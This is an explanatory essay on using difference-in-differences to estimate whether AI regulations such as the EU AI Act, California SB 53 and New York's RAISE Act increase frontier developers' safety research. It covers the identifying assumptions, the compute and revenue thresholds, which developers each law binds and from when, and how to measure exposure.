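# Difference-in-differences on exposure to AI regulation: estimating whether mandates raise safety research

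## What the method compares and what it has to assume

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a policy that applied to some people, firms or places and not to others. The analyst takes the change in the group the policy reached, subtracts the change over the same period in the group it did not reach, and treats the remainder as the policy's effect. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the 1840s and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. They also cite a count in which almost a quarter of the 2018 empirical working papers at the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, mentioned it.

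The EU's AI Act and frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois impose duties on some AI developers and not others, which gives difference-in-differences two groups to compare. In several cases, whether a duty applies depends on how much computation a developer used to train its model. A mandate is any such legal duty, such as publishing a safety framework, evaluating a model for severe risks or reporting incidents. The developers a given mandate covers are bound, and the rest are unbound. Many of these duties touch on safety research (ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, keeping them to their instructions and catching failures), which raises the question of whether mandates make developers produce more of it than they otherwise would. Nobody can observe what a bound developer would have done without the mandate, so any answer has to rely on an estimate. Methods differ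 in what they must assume for that estimate to be valid.

### Two shortcuts that fail

In this invented example, a mandate binds 4 developers and leaves 8 unbound. The outcome is each group's average number of safety papers per developer in the year before the mandate takes effect and the year after.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bound developers | 20 | 32 | +12 |
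| 8 unbound developers | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Gap between the groups | 10 | 17 | +7 |

A before-and-after comparison of the bound developers alone would attribute all 12 extra papers to the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the outcome would not have changed without the policy. Here it clearly would have, because the unbound developers raised their output by half even though the rule did not apply to them. Whatever caused that increase (more money, more staff, a frightening new model) probably affected the bound developers too.

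Someone with data for only one year might compare the groups after the rule and get a difference of 32 − 15 = 17 papers. That difference estimates the rule's effect if the two groups would have had the same output without the rule, which would be roughly true if regulated developers were chosen by lottery. But legislatures choose them by size, computation or revenue, and large developers were already writing more safety papers, so 10 papers of the 17-paper gap existed before the rule.

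Difference-in-differences lets the groups start at different levels and lets both of them change. It subtracts the unbound developers' change from the bound developers' change:

$$(32 - 20) - (15 - 10) = 7.$$

Subtracting the old gap from the new one, 17 − 10, gives the same 7.

### The effect the estimate is aiming at

Statisticians define the target with potential outcomes. Each developer $i$ has two possible outputs in each period $t$: $Y_{it}(1)$, its papers if the rule binds it from period 2 onwards, and $Y_{it}(0)$, its papers if the rule never does. Only one of the two ever happens. Writing $D_i = 1$ for a bound developer, the effect in the second period is

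$$\tau = E[\,Y_{i2}(1) - Y_{i2}(0) \mid D_i = 1\,],$$

the average, over bound developers, of what they did minus what they would have done. Econometricians call it the average treatment effect on the treated. The first half is in the data: 32. The second half is the missing number, and Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, show how the method fills it in. Take the bound developers' own starting point and add the change among the unbound, 20 + 5 = 25. The estimate is 32 − 25, which is 7 again.

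This target is narrower than "the effect of the law". It covers only the four developers the rule bound, and does not measure what would happen if a legislature extended the rule to the other eight, which are smaller and might respond quite differently. Because it is an average, seven papers per developer could mean seven at each of the four, or 28 at one and none at the other three.

The choice of weights also affects what the method estimates. Baker and colleagues use the example of the expansion of Medicaid, American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which 22 states adopted in 2014. California was one of those 22 states, or 4.5 percent of them, but had 27.7 percent of their working-age adults, so the average effect depends heavily on whether it is taken over states or over people. With four developers bound by a mandate, the same choice determines whether one very large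 laboratory makes up a quarter of the estimate or most of it. Baker and colleagues treat the weighted and unweighted estimates as answers to different questions, so in their view a gap between the two doesn't show that the estimate is fragile.

### Three assumptions

Swapping 25 for the missing number is legitimate under three conditions.

The best known is parallel trends: without the rule, both groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount. In symbols,

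$$E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] = E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 0].$$

Roth and colleagues give a simple model in which the parallel trends assumption holds. Suppose a developer's output without the rule is $\alpha_i + \phi_t + \epsilon_{it}$, where $\alpha_i$ is the developer's own fixed level, $\phi_t$ is a shift common to all developers in that period, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is a remainder unrelated to whether the rule binds the developer. Because the fixed levels can differ, the estimate isn't biased if regulators pick laboratories with big safety teams, but it is biased if they pick laboratories whose safety teams were about to grow faster anyway. This is a concern for AI because a rule triggered by training computation applies to developers who are scaling up quickly, and they may well be hiring safety researchers quickly for other reasons. If the bound developers in the example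 would have added 9 papers without the rule, rather than 5, the rule's effect is 3.

The second condition, no anticipation, is that the rule did not change the bound developers' output before it took effect. If it did, their starting point of 20 papers already includes some of the effect. Suppose 2 of those papers were early preparation for the rule. Without the rule, the bound developers would have started at 18 and reached 23, so the true effect in the second period is 9 and the estimate of 7 is too low.

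"Without the rule" can mean two things here. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) distinguishes a world in which nobody ever decided on the policy from one in which it was decided on but did not come into force. If the trends would have been parallel in the first world, early responses bias the estimate by exactly their own size, as in the example. If the trends would have been parallel in the second, the early papers are part of the baseline and cause no bias, but the estimate then measures only what entry into force added for developers who already knew the rule was coming. Someone asking whether a legislature should pass such a law usually wants the comparison with the first world.

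The third condition, no spillovers, is easy to miss because it is built into the notation, which writes a developer's output as a function of its own status alone. But unbound developers might copy a published safety framework, or lose staff to a bound competitor that starts hiring. Suppose 3 of the unbound developers' 15 papers exist because of the rule. Without the rule, they would have gained 2 papers and the bound developers would have gone from 20 to 22, so the true effect is 10. Economists find this assumption hard to do without. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) relaxes the other two conditions together but keeps this one.

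A little algebra puts the three errors in one line:

$$\text{estimate} = \tau + \delta - a - s,$$

where $\delta$ is the extra growth the bound developers would have had anyway, $a$ is their early response and $s$ is the rule's effect on unbound developers. The errors can pile up or cancel. With all three of the invented departures at once (4 papers of extra growth, 2 of early response, 3 of spillover) the true effect is 8, and an estimate of 7 is nearly right by luck. So it is not enough to show that one assumption fails and conclude that the estimate is too high. The direction depends on all three.

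### Papers or percentages

So far, parallel trends has meant that both groups would have added the same number of papers without the rule. It could also mean that both would have grown by the same percentage. The unbound developers went from 10 papers to 15, a rise of 50 percent. If the bound developers would also have grown by 50 percent, they would have reached 30 papers without the rule, and the rule's effect is 2 papers rather than 7.

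Both calculations use the same data but make different assumptions about how many papers the bound developers would have published without the mandate, which nobody can observe. The two answers differ by the starting gap between the groups times the unbound group's growth rate, here 10 × 0.5 = 5 papers. The problem is therefore worst when the groups differ in size and the field is growing fast, both of which are true of AI developers. The two estimates can also have opposite signs. If the bound developers had ended anywhere between 25 and 30 papers, the estimate in papers would be positive and the one in percentages negative.

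The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that parallel trends in wages do not imply parallel trends in log wages, where equal percentage growth appears as equal growth. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that the choice of scale is harmless exactly when trends are parallel for the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average. For any number of papers, the share of developers below that number must change equally in both groups. This happens, essentially, only if the population splits into a part for which treatment is as good as random and a part whose outcomes are not changing over time.

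The paper's illustration uses two groups of workers. In each group, half the workers have earnings that rise over time and follow the same distribution as in the other group. The other half have earnings that differ between the groups but stay constant over time. Average earnings rise by 10.47 in both groups, from 22.65 in one and 51.10 in the other, and average log earnings rise by 0.50 in both. AI developers seem unlikely to fit this pattern. Some share of the laboratories bound by a mandate would need to have the same distribution of safety output as an equal share of the unbound ones, and safety output at all the other laboratories would have to stay flat.

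Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a test of whether the assumption would require a negative share of the population to have some outcome. On American minimum-wage data, the test rejects the assumption for 2007 to 2015 but not for 2010 to 2015. They caution that passing the test does not prove that the choice of scale is harmless. With 4 bound developers, the test would also have very little data.

The choice between measuring growth in percentages and in numbers of papers therefore has to rest on argument. Percentages are the natural scale if safety research grows because every laboratory expands its headcount at about the sector's rate, while paper counts are more natural if every laboratory adds one team of similar size. Proportional growth seems closer to how these firms have grown. If so, an estimated effect in papers will tend to include growth that large developers would have had without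 the mandates. Logarithms, however, are undefined for a developer with no papers in a given year. Researchers should at least choose a scale before seeing the result and report the estimate on the other scale alongside it.

### Why theory leaves the sign open

If we knew in advance whether a mandate should raise or lower safety research, an estimate in the opposite direction could be a warning that the assumptions are wrong, but theory gives limited guidance on which direction to expect.

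A mandate can raise the return to safety work, because fines for failures make preventing them worth more. It can also create demand for new methods. A developer that has to evaluate its models for a severe risk, when no reliable evaluation exists, must pay someone to invent one, and that person may publish the work. But compliance can also take researchers away from publishing, since those best placed to write a safety framework or an incident report are often the ones who would otherwise be writing papers, and it is hard to hire more at short notice. In that case papers can fall while hours spent on safety hold steady or rise. A mandate may also codify what the developers it covers already do, in which case its effect is about zero. A single rule can have all of these effects at once on different outcomes, for example by increasing evaluations while reducing papers.

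Two formal models cover part of the question. Both represent a supply chain in which one company builds a general-purpose AI model and others adapt it for particular uses, and predict how investment in safety changes when a regulator sets a minimum.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, treat safety as a single number. The creator of a general-purpose model and a specialist firm first agree how to split the revenue. The creator then raises safety to some level, and the specialist can raise it further. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level, and each firm's cost rises with the square of what it adds. In their example, without regulation, the creator brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, final safety falls to 0.49, and the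 creator is better off because it can do less, knowing that the law obliges the specialist to make up the difference. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where both firms share in the revenue, some floor below the unregulated level has this effect.

Floors on both firms can work much better. Requiring 0.5 of the creator and 1 of the specialist doubles final safety to 1 and raises both firms' profits, because both would gain from a higher joint level but neither can trust the other to deliver it voluntarily. Frontier-model laws place most of their duties on developers at the creator's end of the chain, so the backfiring case is not the closest match to those laws. In a numerical example with three specialists, a floor on the creator alone raised safety slightly in all three uses.

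*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring result. It considers one provider that serves several competing firms, and defines safety investment as the amount of data the provider and firms collect for safety training. More data means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns. Requiring a minimum investment from the firms never lowers the provider's investment or the total. If the firms already exceed the minimum, nothing changes, because the rule only codifies what they already do. Higher fines for accidents raise investment. Very strict minimums cut profits and may drive the provider out of the market or deter firms from using its AI model. New liability for the provider can raise or lower investment, because it makes accidents more expensive but also makes the business less profitable and so less worth investing in. Investment rises if safety training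 can remove most of the new cost.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement about backfiring to the earlier model's simpler quadratic costs and its lack of explicit downstream competition and bargaining. The order of moves may matter too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the revenue split is settled before the creator invests, so the creator can skimp and keep its share, whereas in Tsoy's the provider invests before bargaining over fees, so it loses money by skimping. Neither paper examines the empirical question of which order is closer to real contracts between AI companies.

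Neither model includes research output. Safety is a property of the product in one and a quantity of training data in the other, and a developer could double either without writing a paper. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are much of what frontier-model laws are about, and compliance paperwork, so it cannot show researchers being diverted to compliance work. The models give good reason to take an estimate of zero seriously and weaker reason to expect a negative one, but they cannot be used to predict the number of papers.

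These results do bear on the no-spillovers assumption, and Tsoy's result for a minimum on the provider's safety investment poses the most difficulty. When the provider invests more, the downstream firms invest less, and as long as they were still investing something of their own, their cuts exactly offset the provider's increase. An analyst who treated the provider as bound by the mandate and the downstream firms as unbound would add the downstream cuts to the provider's increase, and so report an effect larger than that increase even though total safety investment had not changed.

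## Establish which developers each rule binds, and from what date

A difference-in-differences study starts by identifying which developers a rule binds and the date it begins to bind each one. Mistakes here matter a lot because so few developers are bound. In the invented example, misclassifying one bound developer would put a quarter of them in the wrong group.

Coverage is best checked in the statutes, because summaries can omit conditions. The Paypers' news report *New York RAISE Act* defines the large developers that New York's law covers as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Read literally, that would include companies that have never trained a model. The statute also requires that the company has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. It places lighter duties on developers that meet the computation threshold but not the revenue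 one.

The start date depends on the developer as well as the law. If $A_r$ is the date on which rule $r$ begins to apply and $Q_{ir}$ is the date on which developer $i$ first meets its trigger, the rule binds that developer from

$$b_{ir} = \max(A_r, Q_{ir}).$$

A rule binds a company already above its thresholds from the date the law takes effect. If a company crosses the thresholds later, the rule binds it from that day, which outsiders may not be able to observe.

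### The laws and their dates

Computation here means the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Law | Trigger | Who is bound | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | The model's provider | Write technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data |
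| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | The model's provider | Evaluate and attack-test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million of revenue | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | All: publish a transparency report, report incidents within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments |
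| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same two groups | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and registration of large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same two groups | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Training computation above a level set by decree (10^26 FLOP) | Operators of such AI systems | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry |

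| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Applies | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties | 21 April 2021, without these duties | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025; safety duties added in July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
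| Illinois SB 315 | 3 February 2026, as a separate bill of the same name | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | As each duty applies |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Several bills, merged in 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Fines after a grace period of at least a year |

The American rows can be checked against AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025, an unofficial copy of the enacted law), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. South Korea sets its threshold by presidential decree, which the government can change without amending the act, so the South Korean row should follow the decree in force, including any conditions it attaches besides computation.

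The proposal dates are the easiest to get wrong, because legislators can add duties to a bill long after it is introduced. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models, and negotiators agreed the computation threshold only in December 2023. California's SB 53 was introduced in the state Senate on 7 January 2025 and passed there on 28 May, according to Plural's legislative tracker, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). But according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener added the safety duties later, a month after the final version of the state's expert report on frontier AI was published, so the Senate's May vote was on a version without them.

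Illinois went further and replaced a bill's entire text. Digital Policy Alert, another tracker, traces SB 315 back to 24 January 2025, but the Senate passed the replacement text on 21 May 2026, and the legislature adopted it on 29 May. The idea was already public by then, because a bill with the same title and similar duties, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), had appeared on 3 February 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A study that used January 2025 as the proposal date would be looking for responses to a bill that did not yet contain these duties.

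New York changed which developers its act binds after the legislature had voted. BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025) dates the Assembly bill to 5 March 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the version that passed that June, which covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computation for such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* records that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that it adopted California's computation and revenue thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $150 million on training but earned $50 million a year would have faced the full duties under the June version and only the lighter ones under the amended one.

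A bill's drafts can differ from the enacted law in duties as well as dates. A California Assembly committee analysis describes independent audits starting in 2030, apparently in an earlier draft of SB 53, but the enacted law has no audit requirement.

### The EU's duties arrive in steps

The AI Act places documentation duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and adds further duties if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, but a provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The threshold is therefore a good but imperfect guide to which providers the further duties bind.

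According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models had to comply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or recall them began a year later. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. So a provider that released a new model in September 2025 became bound then, but one that only kept selling an older model did not. A dataset needs release dates because giving every EU-bound developer the same start date will get some of them wrong.

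The Commission began enforcement soon after gaining its powers in August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU, describes the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and calls the supervisors' earlier approach "very cooperative". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. From August 2025 to August 2026, providers had legal duties but the Commission could not yet punish violations. If the estimated effect appears only after August 2026, developers may be responding to enforcement more than to the duties themselves.

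The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. New York has a narrower exception for accredited universities in the state doing academic research on AI models, and another for Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Because of these exceptions, the rules don't bind most academic groups. A commercial laboratory's safety team stays in the study, though, because the developer is still bound through the models it sells.

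### Signing the Code is a separate fact

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet the EU duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its public list of signatories is not a reliable list of bound developers, because it can omit developers that the duties bind and include others that they don't.

A copy of the European Commission's list from 9 September 2026 shows 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA that are very unlikely to have trained a model above $10^{25}$ FLOP. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers signed no part of the Code.

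The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that declines to sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta, which said the Code restricts innovation, remains subject to the Act, so Meta belongs in the bound group. Signing is better treated as a separate variable, though it is compromised because companies chose whether to sign. Those that found the Safety and Security chapter easy to accept may already have been doing the work it requires. The list of signatories also changes, so researchers should save dated copies. Newswav's headline gave 26 in the summer of 2025, while the later copy lists 22 if xAI counts as a signatory.

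### Three state laws with one definition

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. The wording leaves it unclear, at least to a non-lawyer, whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model has to count the original developer's computation.

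Under the California and New York texts, a developer qualifies once it begins training a model intending to use that much computation, even if it never releases anything. The revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. A laboratory's status as a "large" frontier developer can therefore change every 1 January, and a laboratory owned by a big company meets the test whatever its own sales are.

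Developers above the computation threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents. But the civil penalties in the California and New York laws, and in the engrossed version of Illinois SB 315, apply only to large frontier developers, so they do not cover this group. The group is probably small, because few companies with revenue below $500 million can afford a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. A study would do best to leave these developers out of the main comparison, then check how the results change when they are added to either the treated or the control group.

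The penalties for large developers are modest too. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and the engrossed Illinois bill allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's 3 percent would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes. New York's follows on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal before then, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois needs two start dates. Its act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that day large developers need a disclosure statement on file, but the two duties most likely to matter, publishing a safety framework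 and hiring an auditor, begin on 1 January 2028.

### Counting the bound developers

New York's law requires its new AI office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and the engrossed Illinois bill contains the same requirement. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. These official lists are better evidence than anything a researcher can assemble, although they may miss a developer that should have filed but didn't.

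Without them, the count depends on estimates of training computation. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of the American one. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, with 9 trillion tokens, comes to about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$. Many leading developers no longer publish these numbers, so the status of a current model is often a matter of inference.

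The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. The other entries below are judgements based on each company's size and released models, and a regulator might disagree with some of them.

| Developer | EU systemic-risk duties | State duties on large developers | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Very likely | Very likely | Signed in full |
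| xAI | Very likely | Very likely | Safety and Security chapter only |
| Meta | Very likely | Very likely | Not signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Likely | Unclear, on computation | Signed in full |
| Nvidia | Likely | Unclear, on computation | Not signed |
| Mistral AI | Likely | Unlikely, on revenue | Signed in full |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Not signed |

By this count, the state laws very likely bind 5 developers, and up to 10 if every unclear case is covered. The EU's heavier duties bind about 9, and up to 11. Other Chinese developers may belong in the last row. The broader EU duties, on all general-purpose models, reach many more companies, probably including most of the Code's signatories. Studying these duties would give more statistical power, but they involve the least safety work.

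All five developers that the state laws very likely bind are also in the EU group. The three state laws differ little in coverage, since Illinois's law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A study that pools the three laws would therefore count the same five companies three times and gain no new bound developers. South Korea's threshold would reach much the same companies if they offer their models there.

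The rules do differ in timing, but their dates are close together. A developer in the top rows of the table faced new EU duties in August 2025, California's law in January 2026, perhaps South Korea's act three weeks later, and EU enforcement in August 2026. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's follow in January 2027. With yearly data, California's law, South Korea's act and the start of EU enforcement all fall in 2026, so comparing 2025 with 2026 for the five developers can't isolate the effect of California's law. Quarterly data would help a little, but laboratories don't finish research projects on a quarterly schedule.

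Only developers in the EU group but outside the state group could be used to separate the effects of the two sets of rules. There are perhaps four: Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral AI. Three of them are outside the state group only if they have stayed below $10^{26}$ FLOP, a threshold they could cross with one training run.

### Duties that call for research and duties that call for documents

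Whether any of these laws should be expected to increase safety research depends on the work it requires. The laws differ more in that work than you would expect from their shared thresholds.

The EU's systemic-risk duties most clearly require research. A provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods and test it by attacking it, which may require new methods. Providers of other general-purpose models must produce a technical file, information for other firms, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, which they could do without employing any safety researchers.

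California's lighter duties are also paperwork. The basic transparency report consists of a website address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

The safety framework for large developers is harder to classify. It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside evaluation and the risks of internal use, but the law sets no minimum standard for the tests. The developer must follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to do so. SB 53 therefore requires about as much research as the developer has promised. Nothing in the text prevents the developer from weakening its framework, though it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days.

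The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. For them the duty mostly codifies existing practice, so an estimate near zero would be unsurprising. That estimate would also fit the law's purpose. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence about AI risks for future policy, with companies designing their own risk management and disclosing the reasons for it. The law could therefore succeed by increasing disclosure without changing research output.

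New York's wording is slightly firmer because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a later bill that Senator Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would set minimum standards for frameworks. If it became law, it would be more likely than the RAISE Act to affect research, because developers could no longer choose how much testing to commit to.

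Illinois's audits require expert work, but mostly from people outside the developer. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must supply the materials and publish a summary of the findings, which may take up its safety staff's time without producing any research. In all three states, investigating an incident might lead to research, but filing the incident report doesn't require any.

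A study of safety papers should therefore code each duty separately. Using a single yes-or-no variable for "AI regulation" would average the effect of the EU's evaluation requirement with that of California's requirement for a website address. If any of these laws has a large direct effect on research, it is most likely the EU's.

### Rules that failed, changed or are still pending

Failed rules are useful because developers may have expected them and then did not have to comply. The best case is California's SB 1047, which would have covered models above $10^{26}$ FLOP that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53, and it would probably have bound much the same developers. If a researcher ran the SB 53 analysis on SB 1047, as though the vetoed bill had taken effect, a large "effect" would have to come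 from early preparation or from faster growth among those developers. Either would cast doubt on the estimate for SB 53.

Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill on frontier developers' safety plans, also failed. It is a weaker test because the developers it would have covered were already subject to laws in California and the EU.

Colorado postponed and then rewrote its 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, and the EU's Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. Both sets of rules concern AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, so they apply mainly to companies that supply or use such systems and reveal little about frontier laboratories. Enforcement of the AI Act's general-purpose duties began on 2 August 2026, the day the high-risk duties had been due to apply before the delay. A researcher with data on companies under each set of duties could compare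 them, but the companies differ in so many other ways that parallel trends would be hard to defend.

Federal opposition complicates the state dates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". He signed it three weeks before SB 53 took effect and eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order repealed neither law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and a developer that expected the courts to strike it down or Congress to override it had less reason to hire. An estimate near zero for early 2026 could therefore mean that the duties had no effect on research, or that developers doubted the duties would last.

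Pending bills such as the FRONTIER Act belong in the dataset too, with the date each text became public, because a developer may prepare for a rule that never passes. The thresholds may also change, because SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The recommendations don't change the law by themselves, but if the legislature adopts one, some developers could become bound by the law or stop being bound without changing their research.

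## Measure exposure and choose the comparison group

A study can measure exposure, meaning how strongly a rule bears on a developer, as a quantity rather than coding each developer as bound or unbound. The binary coding treats a company that sells mostly to Europeans the same as one with a handful of European customers. Several measures of exposure are possible, and they suit different duties.

### Four measures of exposure

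The simplest measure of exposure is a yes-or-no indicator of whether the law binds a developer, and for most of these laws it is also the most accurate. A provider whose model exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP has the same duty to evaluate it whether the model is slightly over the threshold or a hundred times over. But the estimate then depends entirely on the handful of developers the law binds.

Distance from a compute threshold is a second option. If $C_i$ is the computation in developer $i$'s largest training run, its distance from the EU threshold is

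$$\log_{10}(C_i / 10^{25}).$$

On the parameter-and-token estimates given earlier, this distance is 0.58 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.26 for Nemotron-4 340B. Distance is a poor measure of how much a rule demands, because the duties don't grow with it. It is more useful for finding developers close to the line, who may resemble each other and could most easily have stayed below it. Outsiders' estimates of it are also unreliable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, notes that among the makers of recent reasoning models only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or computation. If the compute estimate for Nemotron were twice the true figure, the model would be below the EU threshold.

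Economists studying European privacy law have measured exposure by the share of a business's revenue or users in the EU. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) calculated the share of sales to consumers that went to the EU for each industry in each country. That works for their 276,638 firms, but it gives every firm in the same industry and country the same exposure, so OpenAI and Anthropic would be indistinguishable. A study of AI developers needs a share for each company. Private laboratories rarely publish one, but web traffic and app downloads are rough substitutes.

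A deeper problem is that the response to the AI Act may depend very little on EU share among developers that sell in the EU at all. Under a privacy law, costs plausibly rise with the share because more European customers mean more personal data to handle, but testing a model for severe risks costs about the same however many Europeans use it. The fines don't scale with European sales either, because the EU sets the maximum for both privacy and general-purpose AI violations partly as a percentage of worldwide turnover. Frey and Presidente point out that this gives firms a reason to comply even if they earn most of their revenue elsewhere.

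The last measure is the number of rules in force. Using the start dates $b_{ir}$ from the previous section, it is

$$N_{it} = \sum_r 1[t \ge b_{ir}],$$

which adds one for each rule $r$ that has begun to bind developer $i$ by period $t$. This treats New York's law, which largely repeats California's, as equal to the EU's evaluation duties. It also assumes that a fourth rule has the same effect as the first. A researcher could weight each rule by the research it requires, but would then be choosing the weights. For these laws, bound status seems the best main measure, with EU share as a secondary one.

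### Fix exposure before the rule

Whichever measure a study uses, the standard regression is

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \beta\,(X_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \epsilon_{it}.$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is developer $i$'s safety output in period $t$, $X_i$ is its exposure before the rule, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after the rule takes effect and 0 before. As before, the developer effect $\alpha_i$ is developer $i$'s fixed level, and the period effect $\phi_t$ is the shift common to all developers. If there are two periods and $X_i$ is 1 for bound developers and 0 for unbound ones, $\beta$ is the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate, which is 7 papers in the example with 4 bound and 8 unbound developers.

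Exposure has no time subscript because it should be measured with data from before the rule. A developer can respond to the rule by leaving the EU, which lowers its later EU share. If the regression used that later share, the rule would affect measured exposure, and the developers it affected most could look the least exposed.

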